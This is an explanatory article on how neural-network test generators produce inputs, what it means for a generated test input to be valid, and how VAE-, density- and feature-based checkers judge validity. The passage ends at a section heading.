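# Validity of generated test inputs and distribution-aware testing of neural networks

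## How are neural networks tested automatically, and where do invalid inputs come from?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, which a training procedure fits to examples. An image classifier, the kind of network that testing researchers study most, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its prediction. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. Labelling is expensive, and a test set covers only the situations that somebody happened to collect, so since 2017 software engineers have built test generators, programs that make new inputs intended to cause wrong outputs. These programs report thousands of failures, but some of the inputs are pictures that nobody could label, and others have changed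 so that they no longer match the label that the generator assigns to them. It is unclear what a developer can learn from a "wrong" answer on such a picture.

### Software that can refuse its input, and networks that cannot

Conventional software can reject invalid input. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a square-root function, which should raise an error when given a negative number. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, describe the general pattern, in which a component first checks whether its input is valid and then runs either its normal logic or its error handling.

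A neural network normally has no check for invalid inputs and no error output. Any array of the right shape passes through the same layers and produces one of the network's labels. When Riccio and Tonella's animal classifier is given an image of a car, it outputs an animal label because it has no other labels. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) point out in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* that a network stops only when an input is in the wrong format, such as an image of the wrong size.

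A neural network gives no error message for an invalid input, and *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gives good reason to doubt that a low confidence score can serve instead. Its search started from random pixels, mutated them, and kept the images that raised a network's score for some class. One network tested was a classifier of handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94% on real digits. In fewer than 50 generations, the search produced images for every digit that the network labelled with at least 99.99% confidence and that looked nothing like handwriting. A classifier of photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool. Mutating pixels one by one gave a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though a search that favoured symmetrical and repeating patterns reached 88.11% in 5,000. Retraining the digit classifier with an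 extra "fooling image" class did not solve the problem, since the same search then found new images that fooled the retrained network. The networks are old, but the digit classifier belongs to the LeNet family, which developers of test generators have continued to use.

### One round of test generation

Most generators run some version of the same loop. They start with a seed, such as a picture that people have labelled as a 9. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) accepts as seeds only pictures that the network under test already classifies correctly, since a misclassified picture is a known failure and needs no search. The generator then changes the seed. *FuzzInsight* does this by altering brightness or contrast, or by adding fog, rain or blur. The network labels the changed picture, and the generator compares that label with the expected output, which is still 9 because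 it is copied from the seed. If the network outputs 4, the generator records a reported failure. If the network outputs 9, the generator changes the picture again or moves to another seed, and continues until its budget runs out.

Many generators also steer. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, score each candidate picture $x$ by

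$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x),$$

where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the network's score for label $i$. With 0.70 for "9" and 0.20 for the runner-up "4", the fitness is 0.50, and a negative value means a misclassification. Their search keeps the candidates with the lowest values, recombines them and perturbs them at random. Whenever the best value stops improving, it doubles the size of the perturbation. That is a sensible way out of a dead end, but it also means that a network which holds its answer under small changes receives larger ones, and larger changes are more likely to spoil the picture. (Maryam and colleagues limit the damage by keeping the values they perturb within the range that occurred in training.)

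### The oracle problem

The weak point of the loop is the expected output, because nobody has labelled the changed picture. Software engineers call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that nearly four decades of work on generating inputs had left open how to check the program's behaviour on them. Sometimes a crash is enough to show that the behaviour is incorrect. Otherwise, if there is no specification, a person has to check each case, which is the work automation was meant to save.

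Test generators give each new input its seed's label, assuming that a small change to the seed doesn't alter the correct answer. Maryam and colleagues show how this can fail with three generated images, all counted as misclassified digits. One is still plainly a 9, as expected, so the network has made a mistake. Another is a valid digit but no longer the seed's digit, so the network's answer may be right. The third is not a digit at all. A reported failure is a true failure only when the input is valid and preserves the seed's label. An input is valid, roughly, if a competent person can confidently give it a label from the task.

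Capping the distance between a changed picture and its seed does not reliably separate valid tests from invalid ones. Fog or a change in lighting alters nearly every pixel of a picture that people can still read easily, so a tight cap would reject these realistic tests, and a cap loose enough to keep them would also admit ruined pictures. For this reason, Vekariya and colleagues set no strict cap, though they acknowledge that a change can go too far.

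Duan and colleagues' generator counts a failure whenever the network's prediction on the generated input differs from its prediction on the seed. They treat this change as a sign of an unstable decision rather than a definite error. In their other setting, they run two networks on the same input and count disagreements, which doesn't require a label taken from the seed.

### The early pixel-level tools

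Most experiments in this field use public image collections. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. SVHN contains small colour images of house numbers cropped from street photographs. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The commonly used version of ImageNet contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

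Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, started the line of work, and their oracle was disagreement. DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and an unlabelled seed to which all of them give the same label $c$. It picks one network $j$ at random and changes the picture by gradient ascent, meaning repeated small steps in the direction that most increases a chosen quantity. Here the quantity is

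$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x),$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the score that network $k$ gives to label $c$, $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated, and the two $\lambda$s are weights. The first two terms push network $j$ off the original label while holding the others to it. The search stops when the networks disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong.

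Pei and colleagues allowed only three kinds of change to pictures. Lighting raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount. Occlusion alters a single rectangle, as if something covered part of the lens. Blackout darkens many tiny squares, as dirt on the lens would. From 2,000 seeds, the tool found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each of three MNIST networks, all over 98% accurate, and at least 1,969 for each of three ImageNet networks. In their best-known example, a network that steers a car turned left on the original road picture and right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. The failure is convincing because the road in the darker copy visibly bends the same way.

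Other changes are less safe. MNIST digits are bright strokes on a dark background, so blackout can erase parts of them, and an 8 that loses enough of its left side becomes a 3. Pei and colleagues intended their restrictions to keep tests valid and realistic, but these cover pixel ranges and what a camera could produce, not whether the image still shows the same digit. Disagreement between networks doesn't show that an image is valid either, because at least one network must be wrong only if the image has a correct label, which an unreadable image doesn't have.

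The last term of the formula is meant to increase neuron coverage, which is the fraction of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold for at least one test input. It imitates code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested, since Pei and colleagues found that ten random pictures executed all of the code while activating at most 34% of the neurons. Generators maximise neuron coverage on the assumption that exercising more of a network's behaviour makes errors more likely to turn up. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) identifies this assumption across a survey of 89 papers. Pei and colleagues' own comparison complicates it a little. In three runs on MNIST, adding the coverage term lowered the number of disagreements (from 871 to 776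 in the first run) and raised diversity, which they measured as the average pixel distance from the seed. The coverage term was therefore also moving pictures further from the seed, which was the only basis for their labels.

DLFuzz (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needs only one network. It compares the network's label for the changed picture with its label for the seed, and treats any difference as an error. It keeps an intermediate picture for further changes only if the picture raises neuron coverage and stays within a small distance of the original. This tight limit seems to have preserved what the pictures show. Guo and colleagues themselves inspected all 366 failing pictures, generated from 20 seeds per network, and found none that had changed identity.

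*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) pursued coverage more directly. Its tool, DeepConcolic, adapts a technique that alternates concrete runs of a program with symbolic analysis. It looks for a neuron that no test has activated, picks the existing test that comes closest to activating it, and solves for a new input that does. This is feasible because the most common type of neuron either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once the solver fixes which neurons are on and off, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and linear programming can find the nearest input that satisfies them. On MNIST, the tool reached 97.6% neuron coverage in one setting, compared with 81 to 83% for DeepXplore.

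DeepConcolic includes a validity check, but it tests only whether a generated image lies within a set distance of some labelled image. The limits used to collect failures in the experiments still allow a digit to change a lot. They were either 100 altered pixels, about an eighth of an MNIST image, or a shift of up to 0.3 of the full brightness range in every pixel at once.

### Generative models

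Pixel-level tools produce inputs that stay close to their seeds. Later generators use generative models, which are networks that learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. This makes the generators distribution-aware, meaning that they take into account which inputs the process behind the training data is likely to produce. A generative model builds an image from a latent space, a compact set of coordinates in which a small move can change the style, pose or colour of the whole image.

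Diederik Kingma and Max Welling described the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder network maps a picture to a probability distribution over latent coordinates, with a mean and a variance for each, and its decoder network turns a sample from that distribution back into a picture. Training minimises the reconstruction error (the difference between the picture and its rebuilt copy) plus a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution differs more from a standard normal distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This penalty keeps the latent space smooth. Testers use VAEs to generate inputs and also to check them, because a VAE reconstructs pictures less accurately when they are unlike its training data.

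Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random latent coordinates into pictures, and the discriminator classifies pictures as real or generated. Maryam and colleagues note that the results often look more realistic than a VAE's. However, training is less stable and can end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a narrow range of pictures.

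Diffusion models, introduced by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, generate pictures by removing noise. Training adds noise to pictures step by step until little else remains, and fits a network to reverse the steps. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, also takes a text prompt, so a tester can specify the class in words.

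### How much of pixel space is valid?

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels, so there are $256^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{1888}$. Nearly all of them look like static, because a pen stroke needs long runs of neighbouring pixels with similar grey levels, and randomly chosen levels are unrelated to each other. Riccio and Tonella describe the images that are meaningful for a given task as a tiny portion of the input space.

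Valid images are a tiny fraction of the input space, but there are still a vast number of them. If every pixel in one clear 7 can take any of three adjacent grey levels, there are $3^{784}$, or about $10^{374}$, valid versions that look identical to the eye. Together they make up one part in $10^{1514}$ of the whole space. A generator that stays close to its seed therefore has more valid tests than it could ever run, while one that moves freely through pixel space will almost always produce meaningless images. The network's scores don't show whether an image is valid. Nguyen and colleagues used those scores to guide changes to random noise and reached 99.99% confidence without producing a recognisable digit. A test generator guided by the same scores can rely only on its seed, and on any limits its designers place on the changes, to keep its images valid.

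## What can it mean for a test input to be valid?

Researchers mean different things by a "valid" test input, so two reports that a generator's tests are "mostly valid" may not be comparable. Valid can mean that the input is likely under the distribution behind the training data, that people can read it, that it looks real, that a camera could have recorded it, or that it falls within the conditions the system was designed for. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) point out in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* that Dola and colleagues call an out-of-distribution input invalid even when it clearly belongs to one class, while other authors use the word for any relevant edge case. So the same picture can count as a failure in one experiment and be discarded in another.

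### Likely under the training data

Conventional software has a specification that separates the valid inputs, a set $V$, from the rest. Since a network usually has none, Dola and colleagues take $V$ to be the data distribution that the training examples represent, and they write the aim of training as

$$\Pr\big(N(x) = S(x) \mid x \in V\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $N(x)$ is the network's output, $S(x)$ is the intended output and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate that the developer tolerates. The formula promises nothing about inputs outside $V$. For a single input, the notion becomes

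$$x \text{ is valid} \iff p(x) \ge \tau,$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of the training distribution at $x$ (roughly, how common such inputs are) and $\tau$ is a threshold. Nobody knows $p$ for images, so a validity checker has to estimate it, usually with a generative model.

The argument for this definition is that low density means few training examples nearby, so the network had little chance to learn the right answer. But the formula contains no label and doesn't depend on what the picture shows. Also, if the developer forgot to collect some kind of picture that users will often submit, a density check rejects the tests that would have exposed the omission.

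### Recognisable to people

The requirement that a competent person can confidently label the input comes from Riccio and Tonella. Suppose that $C$ is the task's set of labels and that each of $k$ judges gives an answer $a_j(x)$, which is either a label in $C$ or "none of these". Then

$$x \text{ is valid} \iff \max_{c \in C} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_j(x) = c] \ge \theta,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the share of judges who must agree. The restriction to $C$ is what rules out the car photograph given to an animal classifier, which everyone recognises.

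*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a security contest that used the strictest setting, $\theta = 1$. An attacker had to submit a picture that all the judges called unambiguously a bird, or all called unambiguously a bicycle, and that the model confidently gave the other label. The picture did not have to resemble anything in the training data. Riccio and Tonella showed each picture to two judges, who could choose one of the ten digits or "not a handwritten digit". They counted a picture as valid if both judges chose a digit and discarded it if only one did. This is a little looser than the formula, because the rule as they describe it does not require both judges to choose the same digit.

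### Realistic, or at least physically possible

A realistic input looks like something the sensor recorded in ordinary use. Riccio and Tonella distinguish realism from validity with the example of a digitally altered photograph of a dog, which looks extremely unrealistic but which people may still recognise as an animal. An input can also be realistic but invalid, like the car photograph.

Not everyone separates naturalness from validity. In their survey, Guo and colleagues list naturalness as one of several dimensions of validity, next to correct format and recognisable content. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, want realism for the practical reason that visible artefacts make a failure harder to interpret. If a network misclassifies a dog whose muzzle is smeared, the developer can't tell whether the pose or the smear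 caused the error. This is a good reason to prefer realistic tests, but it seems a weaker reason to discard unrealistic ones, because the network has still misread a picture that people read without trouble.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* that realism and likelihood also need separate measurements. A generative model's compression tends to filter out small pixel-level changes, so the model can miss noise that a person would notice. They therefore choose seeds from dense regions of the feature distribution, then search close to each seed for failures that also score well on perceptual quality. One of their scores, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Such scores measure resemblance to the seed, so they penalise realistic changes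 such as fog, as a cap on pixel distance does.

Physical possibility is a weaker condition. It requires only that some arrangement of objects, light and sensor could produce the input. Pei and colleagues justified the lighting changes and dark specks in their tool this way. The condition admits many atypical inputs. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention cameras that produce blurred images and sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate. Riccio and Tonella remark that the corruptions made by pixel-level generators are hard to observe in the real world unless a camera malfunctions, which makes them possible but rare.

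### Inside the operational design domain

The driving industry limits what a system must handle by defining its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, defines this as the operating conditions under which a system is specifically designed to function. These can include weather, geography, time of day and road type. The domain is a design decision, and engineers can write it down before anyone has collected data. In a railway example from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts set an acceptable brightness for images of a part, and allowed it to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 millimetres.

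In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) show how far a written domain can differ from the training data. Their network finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The domain requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a "landing cone". The cone limits six quantities, including distance (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and roll (up to 10 degrees either way). Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (64%) in a public training set lay inside the cone. The other 36% were outside the domain, even though they were in-distribution for any network trained on the full set. Dario and colleagues removed these images before training.

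An input can also be within a system's design domain but rare in its training data. Hodge and colleagues describe a car built for the European market whose training images include very few examples of some rare traffic sign. That sign is within the car's design domain, although the network may never have learned it, while a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain.

A written domain is an imperfect definition of validity. Dario and colleagues observe that developers often turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify the domain, and it is hard to say what the domain of MNIST would be. Even if the domain limits each property, such as brightness or blur, a picture near several of those limits at once may be unreadable. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) let users describe operating conditions as severity levels of such changes, and three changes with six levels each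 already give 216 combinations. They note that a network that handles fog and motion blur separately may fail when the two occur together. A person might fail on the same picture, in which case the network is not clearly at fault.

Dario and colleagues also define the model scope, the set of all inputs that a particular network handles correctly. This set is a sensible target for a monitor that runs beside the network to catch its errors. It cannot define validity for testing, because every input the network gets wrong lies outside it, so no valid test could fail.

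### Label preservation

Unlike these definitions of validity, label preservation depends on the seed. It requires the correct label for the generated input to be the same as the seed's. In Riccio and Tonella's experiment, every house-number seed was a 5, and one generator turned a 5 into a picture that the judges read as a 1. The picture is valid, and a density-based checker should accept it because a 1 is an ordinary house number. But if the network also classifies it as a 1, the test wrongly reports a failure because it still expects a 5.

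An unreadable image also fails to keep its original label, so a carelessly worded question to human judges will not distinguish it from an image that clearly shows another class. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors answered yes or no to "Is this image a valid example of this class?" A "no" could mean either that the image was unreadable or that it clearly showed something else. The question is good enough for counting true failures but less useful for improving a generator, because an image that has become a different digit can be relabelled and used as a test, while an unreadable one cannot. Riccio and Tonella's judges named the digit they saw, which distinguishes the two faults.

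### Inputs on which competent people divide

Some pictures have more than one defensible label. Weiss and colleagues write $P(c \mid x)$ for the probability that input $x$ truly belongs to class $c$, and call $x$ truly ambiguous if $P(c \mid x) > 0$ for more than one class. For an invalid input, the probability is zero for every class. For a mislabelled input, it is zero for the label that somebody attached. (Taken literally, the definition of ambiguity is very broad, since a one-in-a-million chance of a second class is enough. Any practical use needs a cut-off.)

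True ambiguity is a property of the task, and a network's uncertainty is a poor indicator of it. Weiss and colleagues searched by hand for ambiguous digits among the 300 MNIST test images on which a standard classifier's scores were most evenly spread. They found 18 candidates and thought only a few of those were clearly ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were invalid, and others were ordinary digits that were hard for the network to classify.

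They also give a medical example in which the right response depends on the input. A system examines ultrasound images for cancer. If an image shows an implant, which was rare in training, the input is out-of-distribution, but a human expert can still label it. If the image doesn't contain enough information to decide, it is truly ambiguous, and the best output is a probability. If the picture isn't an ultrasound image, the system should refuse to answer.

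Researchers disagree about whether ambiguous inputs are valid. Weiss and colleagues include them in the valid input space, while Brown and colleagues exclude them. Riccio and Tonella appear to exclude them too, since they require a confident label. Excluding ambiguous inputs is better when counting failures, because if a digit could be a 4 or a 9, neither answer is an error. But they are necessary for testing whether a system can tell when to ask a person for help.

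### Where the notions come apart

The definitions give conflicting results even for ordinary inputs. Some of the judgments about realism below are debatable, but the differences between columns don't depend on them.

| Input | In-distribution | Recognisable, with a label from the task | Realistic | Physically possible | In the design domain | Seed's label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
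| MNIST digit on a grey background | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None written | Yes |
| House number that was a 5 and now reads 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None written | No |
| GAN image with ordinary textures that depicts nothing | Yes, according to checkers | No | No | Doubtful | None written | No |
| Retouched but recognisable dog, for an animal classifier | Probably not | Yes | No | Depends on the retouching | None written | Yes |
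| Car photograph, for an animal classifier | No | No | Yes | Yes | None written | No seed |
| Handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 | Yes, if such digits occur in the data | No, judges divide | Yes | Yes | None written | Undecided |
| Rare European traffic sign, for a European car | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No seed |
| Runway picture from the training set, taken outside the landing cone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No seed |

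The grey digit and the GAN image both come from Riccio and Tonella's experiment, in which automatic checkers made opposite errors on them. The checkers tended to reject MNIST pictures in which a generator had lightened the black background, although people could read them. They accepted the GAN images, which came from a generator tested on ImageNet, because the small-scale textures all occur in real photographs, but people saw an incoherent patchwork. The true density of such patchworks may be very low, but in practice a tester has only the checkers' estimates, which were high because the checkers responded to textures.

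### Do only differences in meaning matter?

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argue that a departure from the training data is of practical interest only when it is semantic, meaning that it changes something relevant to the task. They criticise the usual way of evaluating out-of-distribution detectors, which is to train on one image dataset and treat another as out of distribution. For example, a test might treat Tiny ImageNet as out of distribution for a network trained on CIFAR-10, although both datasets contain dogs, cats, frogs and birds. A detector can score well on such a test by picking up quirks in how people assembled each dataset.

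What counts as semantic depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a program that classifies scenes, but a program that recognises objects only has to identify the bed, and Ahmed and Courville would not want an odd location to lower the program's confidence. They want networks to be robust to camera and compression artefacts for the same reason. On this view, the grey background does not change which digit somebody wrote, so a tester who rejects the picture ignores a real weakness in the network.

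The argument is persuasive for digits but harder to apply to a system with a restricted purpose. Darkness doesn't change what a runway is, but Dario and colleagues' detector was designed only for daylight, so its failure on a night picture would not be a defect in the product as specified. Ahmed and Courville's appeal to context seems to need something like a written design domain to settle such cases.

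### Matching the notion to the purpose

Estimating how accurate a network will be in use requires inputs in the proportions that users will supply. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, start with the simplest method, which is to draw $n$ inputs at random from operational data, label them by hand and take the fraction that the network gets right. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the variance of this estimate is $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. Their own method favours inputs that are likely to fail, then corrects the estimate for the unequal chances of selection. It found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods with the same number of tests. The correction works because the method draws from a fixed collection with known probabilities. A test generator doesn't provide such probabilities, so the error rate in use can't be estimated from 900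 failures in 1,000 generated tests, even if all 1,000 are valid. The estimate also needs to reflect future use, which may have moved away from the training data.

Finding defects requires less. One readable input that keeps its seed's label is enough to prove that the network makes a mistake, however unusual the input is. The design domain then helps to decide whether the developer has to fix it, and likelihood helps to decide what to fix first. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, worry that testers otherwise spend their budget on failures that users will almost never meet. Huang and colleagues build the same concern into a measure of overall robustness,

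$$R = \sum_{\eta} p(\eta)\, R(\eta),$$

where $\eta$ is a small region of inputs around a seed, $p(\eta)$ is the probability that an input falls there, and $R(\eta)$ is the proportion of inputs in the region that the network labels correctly, weighted by how likely each one is. A region where the network is always wrong costs 0.01 if one input in a hundred falls there, and almost nothing if one in a million does.

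Likelihood is of little use in security testing, because an attacker chooses the input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask instead what the attacker is able and willing to submit, and distinguish five cases:

- a change to a given input that people cannot detect;
- any change that preserves the content, such as the identity of the person shown;
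- any input that looks genuine to a person;
- any input with the required content, such as some cat or some working piece of malware;
- any input at all.

Somebody who illegally streams a boxing match must preserve the content, but can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, since viewers will tolerate that. Tests that allow only realistic or nearly unchanged pictures would miss this attack. Even requiring that people can recognise the input can be too strict. Gilmer and colleagues cite hidden voice commands, which are sounds that people can't understand but devices interpret as instructions. A human judge would mark such a recording as invalid, although it could make a voice assistant unlock a door.

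## How does a program decide whether an input is valid?

Programs that check validity compute a score for the generated picture and compare it with a threshold. The score nearly always measures how closely the picture resembles the training data, because developers have thousands of valid examples but rarely have a representative collection of invalid ones. The checkers therefore estimate likelihood, even when testers use them to predict whether a person could label the picture. *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) groups these checkers by whether they rebuild the picture, estimate its density, or measure its distance from the training examples.

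### Rebuilding the picture and scoring the result

Dola and colleagues built a checker that later papers call DAIV, for distribution-aware input validation. It is a VAE trained on the same images as the network under test. In the design they chose, which comes from An and Cho, the decoder outputs a mean and a variance for every pixel instead of a single grey level. To score a picture $x$, the program does the following:

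1. The encoder turns $x$ into a probability distribution over latent coordinates.
2. The program draws $L$ samples $z_1, \dots, z_L$ from that distribution.
3. For each sample, the decoder outputs a mean $\mu_{z_l}$ and a spread $\sigma_{z_l}$ for every pixel.
4. The program calculates how probable the original pixel values are under those means and spreads, and averages over the samples.

The result is the reconstruction probability,

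$$p(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_\theta\big(x \mid \mu_{z_l}, \sigma_{z_l}\big).$$

The spreads reduce the penalty for mismatches where ordinary digits vary. The edge of a stroke falls in a slightly different place in every handwritten 7, so the decoder can give those pixels a large spread, which keeps the penalty for a mismatch there small. A bright speck in a corner that is black in every training image gets a large penalty.

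To set the threshold, Dola and colleagues needed pictures that the checker ought to reject. They took a second dataset with the same image size and no categories in common with the first. For MNIST they used FashionMNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing, and for SVHN they used CIFAR-10. They scored the test images of both datasets, tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the best F-measure,

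$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of rejected pictures that really came from the invalid dataset, and the recall $R$ is the share of the invalid dataset that the checker rejected. On MNIST the best F-measure was 0.99. At that threshold the checker rejected 0.3% of the real digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothes. On SVHN the F-measure was 0.94, with 2.4% of the house numbers rejected and 6.19% of the CIFAR-10 photographs accepted.

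These error rates are low, but the task is easy. Suppose digits score around 100 and clothes around 20. Any threshold from 40 to 80 then gives almost the same F-measure. Half-erased digits may well score 60, though, so whether they count as valid depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold within that range. Riccio and Tonella make a related point. They call the choice of invalid dataset critical because one that overlaps with the valid dataset leads to a threshold that causes many false alarms.

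### Choosing a false-alarm rate instead

SelfOracle, a checker designed for self-driving cars, needs no dataset of invalid inputs. Its VAE has an ordinary decoder that outputs one value per pixel, and its score is the reconstruction error. As Riccio and Tonella describe it, the program computes this error for the training images and uses maximum likelihood to fit a Gamma distribution, which covers positive values and has a long right tail. The tester chooses what share of valid inputs the program may reject, and the program sets the threshold so that this share of the fitted distribution lies above it.

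In an example with invented numbers, the errors of the training images average 0.020 (the mean squared difference per pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1), and the best-fitting Gamma distribution has shape 4 and scale 0.005. 1% of that distribution lies above 0.050, so a tester who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate rejects every input with a larger error. An unusually slanted 7 with an error of 0.031 passes, and a smeared one with an error of 0.058 fails. If the tester accepts only a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the threshold rises to 0.065 and the smeared 7 passes too.

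The tester therefore knows roughly what share of valid tests the checker will reject. The true rate is probably somewhat higher than the chosen one, because a VAE usually reconstructs its training images a little better than new ones. The tester doesn't know how many invalid tests the checker will accept, because the threshold was set without any invalid images.

### Estimating the density directly

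PixelCNN++ is an autoregressive model, meaning that it goes through the picture in a fixed order and predicts each pixel value from those before it. The log-density of the whole picture is the sum

$$\log p(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the values that precede $x_i$. This comes closer to the definition of validity as high density than reconstruction does, because the model outputs the density explicitly. Dola and colleagues repeated their experiment with PixelCNN++ and the same method for setting the threshold. On MNIST it made fewer errors than the VAE (0.14% of digits rejected, 0.56% of clothes accepted), while on SVHN it accepted more of the CIFAR-10 photographs, 10.66%. Zhang and colleagues set its threshold without invalid data, at the point where 95% of valid test images pass.

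The VAE and PixelCNN++ can give very different results on generated tests, even though both separate digits from clothes almost perfectly. For three of the four MNIST networks, the VAE rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's pictures, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. Dola and colleagues conclude that the number of invalid tests depends on the generative model used to count them.

### Measuring distance among learned features

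Checkers based on distance use a neural network to turn each picture into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes its content more compactly than pixels do. They then measure how far this vector is from the vectors of valid pictures.

DeepSVDD trains an encoder $\phi$ that maps valid pictures into a hypersphere, the equivalent of a ball in many dimensions, with centre $c$. The score of a new picture is

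$$d_c(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert_2,$$

and the picture is valid if this distance is no greater than the radius of the trained hypersphere. DeepKNN has no centre. It measures the distance from the new picture's feature vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training pictures, where Zhang and colleagues set $k$ to 50 for MNIST and 100 for photographs taken from a car. With a $k$ that large, a handful of damaged training pictures nearby isn't enough to make an input pass. DeepKNN should also cope better when the valid data form several separate clusters, because an input in the empty space between clusters could still fall inside a single sphere drawn around all of them.

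Both methods depend on what information the encoder keeps. If the features ignore brightness, the checker will accept a digit on a grey background, which is what a tester who cares about readability wants. But if a ruined picture happens to produce familiar features, the distance will not reveal the damage. Zhang and colleagues recommend feature-based checkers for complex images, based on their comparison with human judges.

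### Diffusion models as the reference

All of these checkers need the training data, and a company that buys a trained network may never see it. Kim and Yoo (2025), in *DANDI*, replace it with pictures from Stable Diffusion. Their score is surprise adequacy, which Yoo and others introduced in 2019 to choose test inputs. It treats the activations in one layer of the network under test as a description of the picture, and asks how common such activations are among reference pictures:

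$$\text{surprise}(x) = -\log \hat{f}\big(a(x)\big),$$

where $a(x)$ is the vector of activations and $\hat{f}$ is a density estimated by placing a small Gaussian bump on the activations of every reference picture and adding up the bumps. In the original method the reference pictures are the training set. DANDI instead prompts Stable Diffusion with "A real image of" followed by a class name, varies the random starting noise to get many different pictures, shrinks them to the size the network expects, and runs them through the network to collect their activations.

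The substitution works well for ranking. Kim and Yoo ordered real pictures by surprise under both references and found an average rank correlation of 0.881 on CIFAR-10 and 0.852 on 15 ImageNet classes (1 would mean identical orders). CIFAR-10's "truck" class had one of the lower correlations, 0.783, probably because the class excludes pickup trucks and Stable Diffusion's pictures of trucks include them. Changing the prompt to "a big truck" raised the correlation to 0.820.

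DANDI ranks inputs but sets no threshold, so it cannot yet decide whether an input is valid. A threshold taken from the original method would probably fail, because the raw surprise values often fell in a different range and the two distributions matched closely only after rescaling. The ImageNet network also classified 91.88% of the generated food pictures correctly, compared with 79.05% of the real ones, which suggests that the generated pictures used as the reference are rather typical examples. A valid but untidy photograph may therefore look more surprising than it should.

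*Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) uses a diffusion model in a way closer to DAIV. The model generates a counterpart of the input, and the program compares the two images in the feature space of the classifier it is meant to protect. If they differ greatly, the program marks the input as out-of-distribution.

### Why density can rank pictures the wrong way round

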